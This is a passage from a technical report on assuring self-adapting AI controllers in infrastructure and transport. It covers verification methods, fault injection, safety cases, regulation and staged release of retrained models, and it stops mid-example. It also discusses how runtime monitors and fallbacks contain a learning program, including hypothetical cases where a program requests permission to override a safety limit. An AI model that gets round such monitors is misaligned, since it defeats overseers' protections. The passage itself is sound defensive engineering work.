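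The calculation is fast, so engineers could repeat it every time a vehicle that learns is retrained. A pass would still cover only blends of the pictures they had taken. The study omitted rain, for example, because the simulator draws it with random variation that two pictures cannot represent.

### A racing car with imperfect perception

Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, combined reachability analysis with measured errors. They modelled a one-tenth-scale racing car that used a neural network and laser scans to estimate how far it was from its intended path. Laser reflections are too complicated to describe with an exact formula, so they generated 4,000 runs through a corner. They used half to set bounds on the estimation error and half to check those bounds.

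Geng and colleagues' technique builds on conformal prediction. In its simplest form, engineers take the worst error from each of 1,000 runs, sort the errors from smallest to largest, and use the 951st as the bound. A new run under the same conditions then has at least a 95% chance of staying within it. Geng and colleagues set separate bounds for different parts of the track because errors were larger near the corner.

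A reachability calculation using these bounds covered five seconds of driving. In one of the best results, the car stayed at least 21 centimetres from every wall, and 97.4% of the test runs stayed within the error bounds. The calculation took 211 hours.

The bounds hold with only 95% confidence, so as many as one run in 20 could exceed them, far too many for a hazardous vehicle. The model also excludes tyre slip. A retrained network would make different errors and need new runs and a new calculation, so the method suits a yearly release better than nightly learning. New conditions also require new runs and a new calculation. In a second case study, the researchers blurred the camera images and had to set the bounds from runs with the blur.

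### Verifying a range of updates in advance

Engineers could also verify a whole range of updates at once and restrict learning to that range. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) argue that rechecking a model after every update is often impractical because it takes too much computing, causes delay or requires original data that isn't available. They instead calculate a region around the network's current weights in which every network meets a stated requirement. If the region for one weight runs from 0.75 to 0.85 and training would move that weight to 0.90, the software stores 0.85.

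Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, applied the idea to a program that crosses a frozen lake, a grid of 16 squares, without falling into a hole. The program learned one layout and then adapted to a second one with holes in other places. The researchers tested whether it was still safe on the first layout, and averaged the results over ten training runs:

| How the program adapted | Safe choices beside holes, first layout | Safe crossings, first layout | Success on second layout |
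|---|---|---|---|
| Freely | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| With a penalty for changing important weights | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| Only within the verified region | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The penalty reduced the forgetting but did not prevent it.

The guarantee applies only to the first layout, so the program will still avoid the old holes there but may step into a new one in the second layout. A plant's operators would therefore need to list the unsafe actions for every condition they expect. The proof also works only if the number of situations is finite, and the region may not contain a network that does the new job well. On a lake of 64 squares, performance on the second layout fell slightly.

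### The chance of breaking a limit

Engineers can use probabilistic model checking when a limit depends on parts that sometimes fail or on people, since no proof can guarantee that an operator will answer correctly. They describe the system as a set of states with a probability for each move between them, and software calculates the chance of reaching a state that breaks the limit.

Suppose the tank's learning program asks an operator 50 times a year for permission to keep the pumps slow, and granting it would always be dangerous. The operator refuses 95% of the time, which is safe. In 4% of cases the operator doesn't answer, and the fallback takes over but fails once in 100 attempts. In the remaining 1%, the operator agrees, which switches off the fallback and floods the street.

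chance of a flood per request = 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0104

chance of a flood per year = 1 − (1 − 0.0104)⁵⁰ = 41%

If the operator cannot switch off the fallback, a wrong answer is no worse than no answer. The chance per request then falls to 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, and the chance per year falls to 2.5%.

Now suppose one request in five arrives while the operator is busy, and that a busy operator fails to answer 30% of the time and wrongly agrees 5% of the time.

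| Chance of a flood per year | Operator can switch off the fallback | Operator cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Operator always free | 41% | 2.5% |
| Operator busy for one request in five | 62% | 5.4% |

Preventing the operator from switching off the fallback helps far more than keeping the operator free. The software can also leave the learning program's choices open and search for the worst ones. If an adaptation could raise the number of requests to 200 a year, the 5.4% would rise to 20%, so the number of requests needs a limit too.

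The probabilities should come from the operator drills. The example assumes that the fallback is no more likely to fail when the operator is busy, but a bad storm could overload the operator and cut the power to the pumps at the same time.

The method can also screen new controllers. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes controllers, and each one must pass this kind of check before it runs.

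How much a passed check shows about safety depends on the threshold. Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues (2026), in *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems*, simulated an autonomous ship that updates its probabilities at sea and makes an emergency stop to avoid the most dangerous situations. They disturbed the model in 20 ways. A ship with a fixed controller broke its requirements every time, while the adaptive ship met them in 14 cases. However, one requirement only limited the chance of a near collision within the next 50 situations to below 95%. The 14 successes show that the method can restore compliance with a stated threshold, but not that the ship was safe.

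Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, set a much stricter target for driverless freight trains travelling at up to 120 km/h. The obstacle detector must wrongly report a clear track less than once in 10 million hours. Their design has three modules, each with two detection channels, such as a neural network and a conventional image-processing program. A module reports an obstacle if either channel does. They found that the design could meet the target if the channels fail independently.

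The rate at which both channels miss an obstacle depends heavily on whether their misses are independent. Suppose each channel misses one obstacle in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both channels miss one in a million. If a tenth of the misses have a shared cause, such as fog, both miss about one in 10,000, or 100 times as many. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore require a statistical test of independence.

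### Injecting faults

Fault injection means causing faults on purpose to see how the system responds. Engineers usually start with the real control software and simulated equipment. For the tank, they can work out beforehand what each fault should do at worst:

| Fault | Worst result | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The level sensor freezes at 3.4 m | The fallback never starts, and the street floods after three hours | Software distrusts a reading that hasn't changed for an hour and runs the pumps at full speed |
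| The command for full pumping arrives late | The level peaks at 3.9 m after a one-hour delay, and passes 4.0 m after a two-hour delay | The command takes effect within an hour |
| A limit on electricity use holds pumping to 0.2 m an hour | The level rises by 0.1 m an hour, from 3.7 m to the top in three hours | The flood limit overrides the electricity limit |

The same faults may have different effects while the system is changing itself, so engineers should also inject them halfway through the installation of a new model. They should test faults in pairs too. Twelve faults make 66 pairs, which is manageable in simulation.

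Engineers should also test the system with the learning program replaced by one that always issues the most harmful command it is allowed to give. If the fallback can contain that program, the result provides some evidence about future versions too, whereas a test with the present program mainly shows how that program behaves. The Collins Aerospace taxiing tests, which used a deliberately flawed network, were a milder version of this.

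Realistic simulation is slow, so the choice of tests matters. In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024), each simulated run down a runway took about three minutes, which allows 480 runs a day. The testing software uses earlier runs to learn where the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour lies, then picks the next run near it. It found different weaknesses in two neural networks, but the aircraft taxied satisfactorily with either because the steering controller compensated. Finding both the weaknesses and the compensation required testing the networks separately as well as testing the whole aircraft.

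Baheri and colleagues suggest using fast, simple simulators to choose which cases to run in a slow, realistic one. They also warn that software searching for failures tends to find similar ones repeatedly, so 50 failures may have only one cause.

A simulation can look right to people and still produce the wrong response from a network. Ghalan and colleagues first tried a standard formula for fog, which matched the simulator's fog images reasonably well. They abandoned the formula because the steering network reacted far more strongly to its fog than to the simulator's. Fault injection also cannot give a failure rate, because engineers choose the faults rather than wait for them to occur.

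### How many hours without a failure

Statistical testing does give a bound on the failure rate. Suppose failures occur at a constant rate of r per hour. The chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. After n hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound is therefore:

failure rate ≤ 3 ÷ n per hour

Showing that a system fails less than once in 10 million hours, the target for the freight trains, takes 30 million hours of operation without a failure. Running continuously, one unit would need about 3,400 years and a thousand units about 3.4 years. A single failure raises the total to about 47 million hours.

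*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95% confidence in a bound on the failure rate means that a system with a higher failure rate would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. People often misread it as a 95% chance that the system is safe enough.

The calculation also assumes that the units are alike and do not change, which is a serious problem for systems that learn. Plants that learn from their own data become different from one another, so their operating hours cannot simply be added together. If a plant retrains every night, each version runs for only 24 hours, and a day without a failure shows only that the version fails less than once every eight hours.

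Statistical testing therefore works best for parts that stay the same and for limits where occasional violations are acceptable. If one violation in 1,000 hours is acceptable at the plant, a fixed version needs 3,000 hours of testing, or about four months.

### Counting hours from before a change

Test hours logged before a system adapts apply only to the earlier version. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires reliability tests to use the software version that the claim covers. It says data from earlier versions of a learned component are probably unusable, because people cannot explain the models well enough.

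The old hours may still count if the whole system's safety depends on a part that has not changed. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a vehicle's failure rate might stay roughly constant while its learned software evolves if a conventional safety system catches most of the errors. They also note that new software changes the errors the safety system has to catch, which weakens this argument.

Counting the times the fallback had to act is safer. If it has worked 3,000 times without failing, its failure rate is below one in 1,000 at 95% confidence. Engineers can keep using this figure after an adaptation if they show that the new situations are no harder for the fallback. If the level used to rise slowly past the threshold and now rises as fast as the pumps permit, the 3,000 successes are much weaker evidence. As with a safety trip, engineers also have to check that the fallback doesn't have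 to act more often than before.

Another argument is that the new situation is probably no worse than the old one. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much this belief helps when a vehicle moves from winter to summer driving. In their example, an assessor starts out 80% confident that the chance of failure in each season is below one in 10,000 per driving scenario, and 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. The assessor wants to support the claim that the chance of failure in summer is below one in 1,000.

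After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident in the claim. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would, and further winter driving adds less and less. The vehicle's software stayed the same in this example. After retraining, the assessor would need separate grounds for believing that the new model is no worse. A better average score would not be enough if the model had become worse in a rare, dangerous situation.

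Both arguments need detailed records. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that a log that records failures but not their type can lead even an assessor who tries to be cautious to dangerously overestimate the software's reliability. For a safety monitor, the log should distinguish missed dangers from needless interventions, and record the software version and conditions each time. Assessors should not count successive checks as independent tests, because if a monitor checks ten times a second while a vehicle approaches one barrier, those checks are closer to one test than to hundreds.

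### The test plan

A test plan gives each limit a method, a pass criterion and a known gap. For the storm-water tank, it could look like this:

| Limit | Method | Pass criterion | Known gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water never rises above 4.0 m | Formal proof for the monitor and fallback | At most 3.7 m for every permitted pump speed | Storms that raise the level by more than 0.3 m an hour |
| The same limit when equipment fails | Fault injection, with the most harmful permitted commands | At most 4.0 m for every listed fault and pair of faults | Faults missing from the list; errors in the simulator |
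| Pump speed stays within its permitted range | Formal proof for the command check, then tests at both ends of the range | No command outside the range reaches the pumps | A pump that does not follow its command |
| Operator error causes a flood in fewer than 1% of years | Probabilistic model checking, with results from drills | Below 1% for the highest permitted number of requests | A storm that affects the operator and the fallback together |
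| The fallback fails less than once in 1,000 uses | Statistical testing | 3,000 realistic uses without a failure | Harder situations after an adaptation |
| Retraining never reintroduces a listed unsafe action | Calculation of a verified region for updates | Every stored update lies within the region | Situations missing from the list |

The tank in the worked example fails the test in the fourth row, because its chance of a flood is 5.4% a year even when the operator cannot switch off the fallback. A fallback that failed once in 1,000 uses instead of once in 100 would reduce this to about 0.5%, which would pass. The test in the fifth row checks whether the fallback is that reliable, so the team has to finish that test before relying on the result of the fourth.

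The team should write down the criteria before running the tests, or it will be tempted to adjust them to fit the results. Each gap needs a named person responsible for it and, where possible, a measurement that would reveal it. For the first row, a flow meter could alert the operator when the inflow exceeds the range in the proof.

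## Making the safety case in infrastructure and transport

A completed test plan produces separate results. For the storm-water tank, these include a proof about the pumps, a record of the fallback's successful uses and the outcome of an operator drill. Before the tank enters service, someone has to combine them into a safety case that an outside assessor can challenge.

*Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2018) quotes a standard definition that requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" for a given use in a given environment. Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that divides a claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. Assumptions have their own symbol, so a reader can find them quickly.

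### A safety case for one limit

The claim for the tank is that the water stays at or below 4.0 metres in every storm that raises the level by up to 0.3 metres an hour, whatever the learning program does. The reasoning is the earlier proof that the monitor and fallback keep the water at or below 3.7 metres. Applying that proof to the real tank depends on five smaller claims:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption | Strongest doubt |
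|---|---|---|---|
| Full pumping outpaces the storm | Formal proof; pump tests | Inflow and pump capacity stay within the ranges in the proof | A storm may be heavier, and pumps wear |
| The monitor knows the true level | Two sensors of different types; calibration records | The sensors do not fail in the same way | Foam or debris could mislead both |
| The pumps obey the monitor | Fault injection; 3,000 uses without a failure | Those uses were as demanding as a severe storm | The storm may cut the power |
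| The learning program cannot alter or delay the monitor | Separate hardware; tests with the most harmful permitted commands | The permissions table lists every connection | A maintenance laptop may connect the two |
| Nobody leaves the monitor switched off | Bypass key and alarm; operator drills | Staff respond to the alarm | In a storm, it is one alarm among many |

An assessor can quantify some of these doubts. If wear reduces full pumping from 0.4 to 0.25 metres an hour, the heaviest storm raises the water by 0.05 metres an hour even with every pump running. The level then climbs from 3.7 to 4.0 metres in six hours. If both sensors read 0.3 metres too low, the water may reach 4.0 metres before the monitor reacts.

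Checking the rows one at a time can miss a problem, because they all use the same safety margin. A sensor that reads 0.2 metres too low lets the water reach 3.9 metres, and so does a command that arrives an hour late. Each fault is tolerable alone, but together they raise the water to 4.1 metres and flood the street. An assessor should check how much of the margin each row uses and whether the total stays within it.

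Doubts about the claims also add up. If an assessor is 95% sure of each of the five claims, the chance that all of them are true could be as low as 75%. An argument that depends on many fairly convincing claims can therefore be weak, although a false claim does not always lead to a flood.

Some doubts can only be settled once the system is in service. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's approach, in which analysts link each claim to possible challenges and to measurements that would reveal them. For the tank, a flow meter reading above 0.3 metres an hour would challenge the first claim, even if the street stayed dry.

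### ENTRUST: completing the case while the system runs

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that certifying a system only as it stands before deployment is a poor fit for systems that change in service. With ENTRUST, a method from Calinescu and colleagues, engineers write the safety argument in advance and leave gaps for evidence that only the running system can produce.

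One of their examples is an underwater vehicle that surveys the ocean with three sensors. The vehicle can switch each sensor on or off and change its own speed. It has four requirements:

1. It takes at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements in every 10 metres.
2. Its sensors use at most 120 joules in every 10 metres.
3. If several configurations meet both requirements, it picks the one with the lowest cost, a weighted sum of energy and travel time.
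4. If it finds no suitable configuration within two seconds of a change in a sensor, it stops.

Before deployment, engineers model the controller and use a model checker to examine every state the model can reach. They verify that the controller never gets stuck, that it finishes each analysis it starts, and that it always selects zero speed when the two seconds run out. This evidence goes into the argument permanently. The engineers do not yet know how fast the sensors will work at sea, so they cannot verify the first three requirements and leave those places in the argument empty.

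The vehicle starts with sensors 2 and 3 on, at 2.8 metres per second. In one simulated failure, sensor 3 slows down. The controller enters the new rate in its model, calculates the results for the available configurations, and selects sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 metres per second. The model predicts 21 accurate measurements every 10 metres, and the software inserts that result into the argument as evidence for the first requirement. With its old configuration, the vehicle would have taken only 13.

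Calinescu and colleagues tested ENTRUST on this vehicle and on a currency-trading service, with simulated failures and recoveries. In every scenario, the controller made the right choice and the software produced a complete argument. Checking each general property of the controller before deployment took less than 12 minutes, and choosing a new configuration during operation took less than two seconds.

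The speed depends on having few options. The trading service used six outside services with two suppliers for each, which gives 64 combinations. Checking each combination took up to 30 milliseconds, or up to about 1.9 seconds for all 64. A third supplier for each service would give 729 combinations, and checking them could take 22 seconds, well past the two-second deadline. Calinescu and colleagues say this version can handle at most hundreds of configurations and suggest faster methods for larger systems.

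The evidence also relies on the model's predictions. If the model overestimates the number of accurate measurements by slightly more than 5%, the vehicle takes fewer than 20 even though its safety case shows 21. The proof about stopping covers the controller's decision but not the motor's response. ENTRUST assumes that engineers have separately shown that the vehicle works and that its requirements are correct.

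Calinescu and colleagues judged the finished safety cases themselves, and they acknowledge the method would need industrial evidence before they could approach a regulator. So far, ENTRUST is a convincing demonstration for systems that choose among listed configurations. A system that retrains a neural network would need another way to produce evidence about each new network.

Later research has not removed the practical difficulties. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) finds that methods for updating safety cases during operation generally make little use of the verification done beforehand. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reports that live data can overwhelm the people and tools that process it, and that no common standards exist for revising an argument automatically. An assessor also needs to know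 what the software does when evidence expires. If new conditions invalidate the data behind a threshold, the system may still be safe, but the software should mark the claim as unsupported until someone replaces the evidence.

### Operational technology

Operational technology is the computers and networks that monitor and control physical processes such as power and water. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance on using AI in these systems. Nine agencies from seven countries published it jointly in December 2025, including CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and agencies from Britain, Germany and Australia.

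The agencies advise operators to "limit" active control by AI without a human in the loop, which is weaker than a ban, and cite safety and delays as reasons. Citing delays is puzzling, because waiting for a person adds delay. If an AI program is too slow for a fast control loop, the operator should keep it out of that loop.

Read strictly, the advice would require a person to approve most commands. A cooling program that acts every five minutes could need 288 approvals a day. Another passage supports a more practical reading, suggesting that where AI updates the control logic itself, operators use safety thresholds, other sensors or changes of state to decide when a person intervenes. A water company could let a program adjust pump speeds within a narrow range and require approval to go outside it. The company would still need automatic protection because, as the agencies warn, problems can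 escalate before operators notice them.

They advise more firmly that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology, because the models can produce plausible but false information. This advice does not settle whether a language model may write a controller that verified software checks before use. Arguably the checker makes the safety decision in that case, but a company relying on that argument should scrutinize the checker as closely as any other safety function.

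CISA and its partners also recommend setting thresholds for returning to non-AI control, letting operators disable AI features, and logging the AI's actions under a unique identity. They acknowledge that existing AI standards mostly concern office and business computing. A plant therefore still needs the functional safety standards for its trips and interlocks.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act is law, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Under a July 2026 amendment, the duties for critical infrastructure start on 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI in certain products with their own safety legislation, they start on 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

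The human-oversight duty is in Article 14, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives in its amended form. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
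- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state.

Article 14 does not require a human to approve each action, so a human-on-the-loop arrangement can comply. The words "safe state" are important for infrastructure because a stop button that switched off the tank's pumps would flood the street. The button should stop the learning program and leave the pumps to the fallback.

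The duty covers fewer systems than the phrase "critical infrastructure" suggests. A system used in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity is high-risk only if it is a safety component. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples from guidelines that were still in draft in September 2026:

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Adjusting traffic lights in response to traffic | Analysing traffic without changing anything |
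| Measuring pressure in a water network | Predicting when a gas pipeline needs maintenance |
| Predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water | Forecasting electricity demand while separate systems handle safety |

Some of the examples are hard to reconcile. Software that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions is high-risk, but software that detects anomalies for an operator to check is not. A company might avoid the high-risk category by placing an operator between the software and the grid. It would then have no duty under Article 14 to show that the operator can check the anomalies effectively.

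Separating safety functions could have a similar effect. If a conventional monitor protects a plant, the learning program it supervises may not count as a safety component, and the monitor may not count as AI. This separation is often good engineering, but it can put a plant outside Article 14 even though the plant still depends on people to notice problems.

Cars, trains and aircraft are in a separate group, to which only a few provisions of the Act apply directly. The list of those provisions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* does not include Article 14. EU lawmakers must instead take the high-risk requirements into account when they write rules for those sectors.

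Companies also lack an agreed measure of effective oversight. A company that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. Only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

### Roads

The UN's vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). One set is a UN Regulation, for countries that approve vehicle types before sale. Countries have six months to object to a new Regulation, so it was not yet in force in early December 2026. The other set, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, takes effect in a country only when that country writes it into law. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global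 Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, expect Canada to update its standards in the coming years.

According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the technical regulation requires a manufacturer to run a safety management system, test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, write a safety case, and monitor and report on the vehicles after deployment. Because approval depends heavily on the safety case, approval authorities need staff who can find the weak step in an argument as well as witness a braking test. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) describes the rules as a beginning, not final validation of the technology.

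Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle drives itself only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A company therefore cannot call a vehicle self-driving if the vehicle needs an attentive person behind the wheel to make up for weak automation. The Act also requires safety principles under which self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

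The British government authorises a vehicle for particular places and circumstances, and a named company is responsible for keeping it up to the standard. The company would remain responsible if the vehicle changed its own driving software. Some vehicles will have a "user-in-charge", who must take over when properly asked but cannot be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives itself. In 2025, the government said it planned to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027, with pilot passenger services from spring 2026.

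UL 4600, whose third edition dates from 2023, is a voluntary American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products. It lists hazards and weaknesses that a safety case must address and requires independent assessment, but it does not prescribe a technology or a pass mark. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds tied to particular claims. If a truck's safety case claims that it keeps a safe distance, the company could count how often the gap becomes too short. Too many short gaps would disprove the claim even if the truck never crashed. Such indicators are especially useful for a vehicle that adapts, because they can show that an argument has failed before anyone is hurt.

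### Railways

European railways had formal safety cases long before driverless cars. The standards for them come from CENELEC, the European committee for electrical standards. EN 50129, whose current edition dates from 2018, sets out the safety case for electronic signalling systems. EN 50716, published in 2023, covers railway software and replaces EN 50128.

Under EN 50129, a supplier writes a general safety case for a product and lists its assumptions as conditions that users must meet. The railway then has to show in its own safety case that it meets each condition on its line. For example, a train protection system might require every train on the line to be able to brake at 0.8 metres per second squared. If a learning program could change the braking, the railway could no longer show that it met this condition, and an assessor would find the gap by checking the list.

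EN 50128 advised against letting software in safety functions reconfigure itself during operation or use AI to correct faults. A project that did either had to justify it in writing. A learning program on a railway therefore fits most naturally in driving or timetabling, under a separate protection system that does not learn.

### Aircraft

European and US aviation regulators both distinguish models that finish learning before approval from models that keep learning in service. In 2024, EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, issued the second version of its machine-learning guidance, which covers only models that developers freeze before approval. The guidance includes systems that assist people and systems that work with them as a team. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

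The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in operation. It proposes starting with less risky uses of AI and building on that experience. The roadmap sets out the regulator's direction but does not give manufacturers a way to certify an autopilot that keeps adapting in operation.

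Regulators have allowed simpler forms of self-change more readily. In 2018, Calinescu and colleagues cited British rules that let drones of up to 20 kilograms adapt functions such as power management and collision avoidance if the operator could see them. For larger aircraft, runtime assurance looks most promising, because the regulator could approve a monitor and fallback that stay fixed. ASTM's standard gives a learning autopilot as an example, but a manufacturer would still have to persuade the regulator to accept the design for a particular aircraft.

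The sectors compare as follows:

| Sector and document | Status | Limits | Human role | Self-change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational technology: joint guidance | Voluntary since December 2025 | Safe operating bounds; thresholds for leaving AI control | In the loop for most active control | Extra intervention points when AI updates control logic |
| EU infrastructure: AI Act | High-risk duties start in December 2027 | A stop that leaves the system in a safe state | Able to understand, override and stop the system | The Act covers AI that adapts after deployment |
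| Road: UN rules | Adopted in June 2026; Regulation not yet in force | Set out and defended in the safety case | No driver needed | Monitoring and reporting after deployment |
| Road: Britain's Act | Full implementation planned for late 2027 | Authorised places and circumstances | Nobody watching in order to intervene immediately | The company must keep the vehicle up to standard |
| Road: UL 4600 | Voluntary; third edition from 2023 | Indicators with thresholds | Safety does not rest on a supervising driver | The safety case must stay up to date |
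| Rail: CENELEC standards | EN 50129 from 2018; EN 50716 from 2023 | Conditions that suppliers pass to users | Independent assessment of the case | Older software standard advised against it in safety functions |
| Air: EASA | Guidance from 2024; consultation opened in November 2025 | Stated operating conditions for the model | Assisted by AI or teamed with it | Guidance covers frozen models only |
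| Air: FAA | Roadmap from 2024 | Existing aviation safety requirements | Responsibility stays with people | Separates "learned" from "learning" AI |

### Safety or blame

The documents in the table differ on human oversight. The December 2025 guidance treats a human in the loop as a safeguard, while under Britain's Act a vehicle that needs someone watching does not count as self-driving. The underlying dispute is whether requiring a person makes a system safer or mainly provides someone to blame.

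CISA and its partners argue that operators supply context, catch errors and stay in practice for emergencies. They also write that "humans are responsible for functional safety", and critics worry about which humans will end up responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When the system fails, the operator takes the blame, even though they may have had little control over what happened.

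A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 partly supports both sides. An Uber test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, while the safety operator was looking at a phone. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, and it did not alert the operator in time. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

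Supporters of human oversight can point to US accident investigators' conclusion that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. They can also argue that a well-written duty protects operators. Article 14 makes the provider responsible for designing a system that people can oversee, so naming an employee as the overseer is not enough.

The critics' best reply is that inattention was predictable. The same investigators faulted Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about complacency. Telling people to remain aware of automation bias, as Article 14 requires, does not show they can resist it. The legal and policy scholar Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), proposes that an organisation should have to show that its form of oversight works before relying on it. Green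 studied government decisions about people, but his proposal suits a control room even better, because engineers can measure operators' errors in drills.

The argument that oversight keeps people in practice is sound, but it supports regular manual operation and drills more than approval of every action. The argument may also weaken over time. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect AI to gradually displace infrastructure workers and leave fewer opportunities for people to intervene in real time.

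A safety case can test how much a human operator reduces risk by recalculating the risk without one. In the earlier tank example, the operator refused 95% of the 50 dangerous requests a year, failed to answer 4% and approved 1%. The chance of a flood was 41% a year if approval switched off the fallback, and 2.5% if it did not. Without an operator, the fallback would have to handle all 50 requests. Since it fails once in 100 attempts, the chance of a flood would be 39.5% a year, slightly lower than with an operator who can switch it off. A rule that requires only a human in the loop would accept either design with an operator.

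## Approving changes and checking the limits in service

A safety case describes a system as it was when people approved it. Once the system is in service, its program retrains, technicians replace parts, and managers ask for looser limits. People therefore need a rule for which changes the system may make alone, which need a person's approval, and which reopen the safety case.

### Who may accept a change

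For the storm-water tank, the division could look like this:

| Change | Example | Who accepts it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A choice the permissions table already allows | A different pump speed within the permitted range | The system, which logs the change | The existing safety case |
| New behaviour under the same limits | A retrained model | A named engineer | Tests and a staged release |
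| Anything the safety case assumes | A new level sensor, a smaller pump or a higher trigger level for the monitor | A safety engineer and an independent assessor | A revised safety case |

The size of a change is a poor guide to how it should be approved. Changing one number in the monitor requires a new review of the safety case, but replacing the whole learning program may not if the monitor and fallback can keep any program within the limits and don't have to intervene more often than before.

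An engineer can approve each retrained model if there are only a few a year. A program that retrained daily, as in the cooling trials, would need 365 approvals a year, and the engineer would soon stop reading the requests. People can instead approve the retraining procedure once, let software accept each version that passes fixed tests, and review the results every week. This is reasonable only where a verified monitor, or a verified region for updates, limits the harm a bad version could do.

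The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach. A provider that substantially modifies a high-risk system must have it assessed again. Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the system will continue to comply.

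The Act does not set a maximum range for such changes. A provider might write only that "the model will retrain on new data", which covers almost any change and gives an assessor nothing to test. A useful plan for the tank would state that the program retrains at most once a week, uses only this tank's data, and changes nothing except the model's weights. It would also specify the test each version must pass and what happens if a version fails. Adding a new sensor would fall outside the plan.

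### Releasing a learned update

Suppose a company runs 40 such tanks and has a new version of the learning program. It can release the update in five steps:

1. **Train apart from live control.** The training computer receives copies of the data and has no connection to the pumps. Engineers save the data, code and settings so that they can rebuild the version later, and then run the tests in the test plan.
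2. **Run in parallel without authority.** In this arrangement, often called shadow mode, the new version receives live readings and proposes commands. Software logs the commands but does not send them to the pumps.
3. **Release to a small part.** The new version takes control of two tanks where a failure would do the least harm. Engineers call this a canary release. A company with only one tank could restrict the new version to light rain, or to hours when staff are present.
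4. **Compare.** Engineers compare the two tanks with the other 38 in the same storms, using criteria they wrote down beforehand.
5. **Widen or revert.** If the results are good, the company moves to ten tanks and then to all 40. If not, it restores the previous version.

Shadow mode reveals obvious faults safely, but it cannot show the effects of the new version's commands. If the new version had been in control and had pumped more slowly, the tank would have been fuller an hour later, but the log contains only the new version's responses to the lower level that the old version produced.

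A canary release fills that gap but can miss rare faults. Suppose the new version causes a near miss in one storm out of 100 at each tank. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, engineers need to observe about 300 storms, counting each tank separately. That would take 150 storms with two tanks, or about eight with 40. The fault may therefore appear only after full release, so engineers have to continue the comparison after that point.

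The company should rehearse reverting to the old software before it needs to, because restoring that software may not be enough. It does not lower the water, so the fallback may have to empty the tank first. If a technician has recalibrated a sensor since the old version last ran, that version may calculate the wrong water level. Data from the failed release also remain in the training records, and unless engineers mark them, the next version may learn the same fault.

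### Comparing with a fixed baseline

A series of small losses can remove much of a safety margin even if every update passes its test. Suppose engineers replay 200 recorded storms in a simulator and find that, with the approved version, the water always stays at least 100 centimetres below the level at which the monitor acts. They accept an update if it reduces this margin by no more than 5%. Each update then reduces it by 1%:

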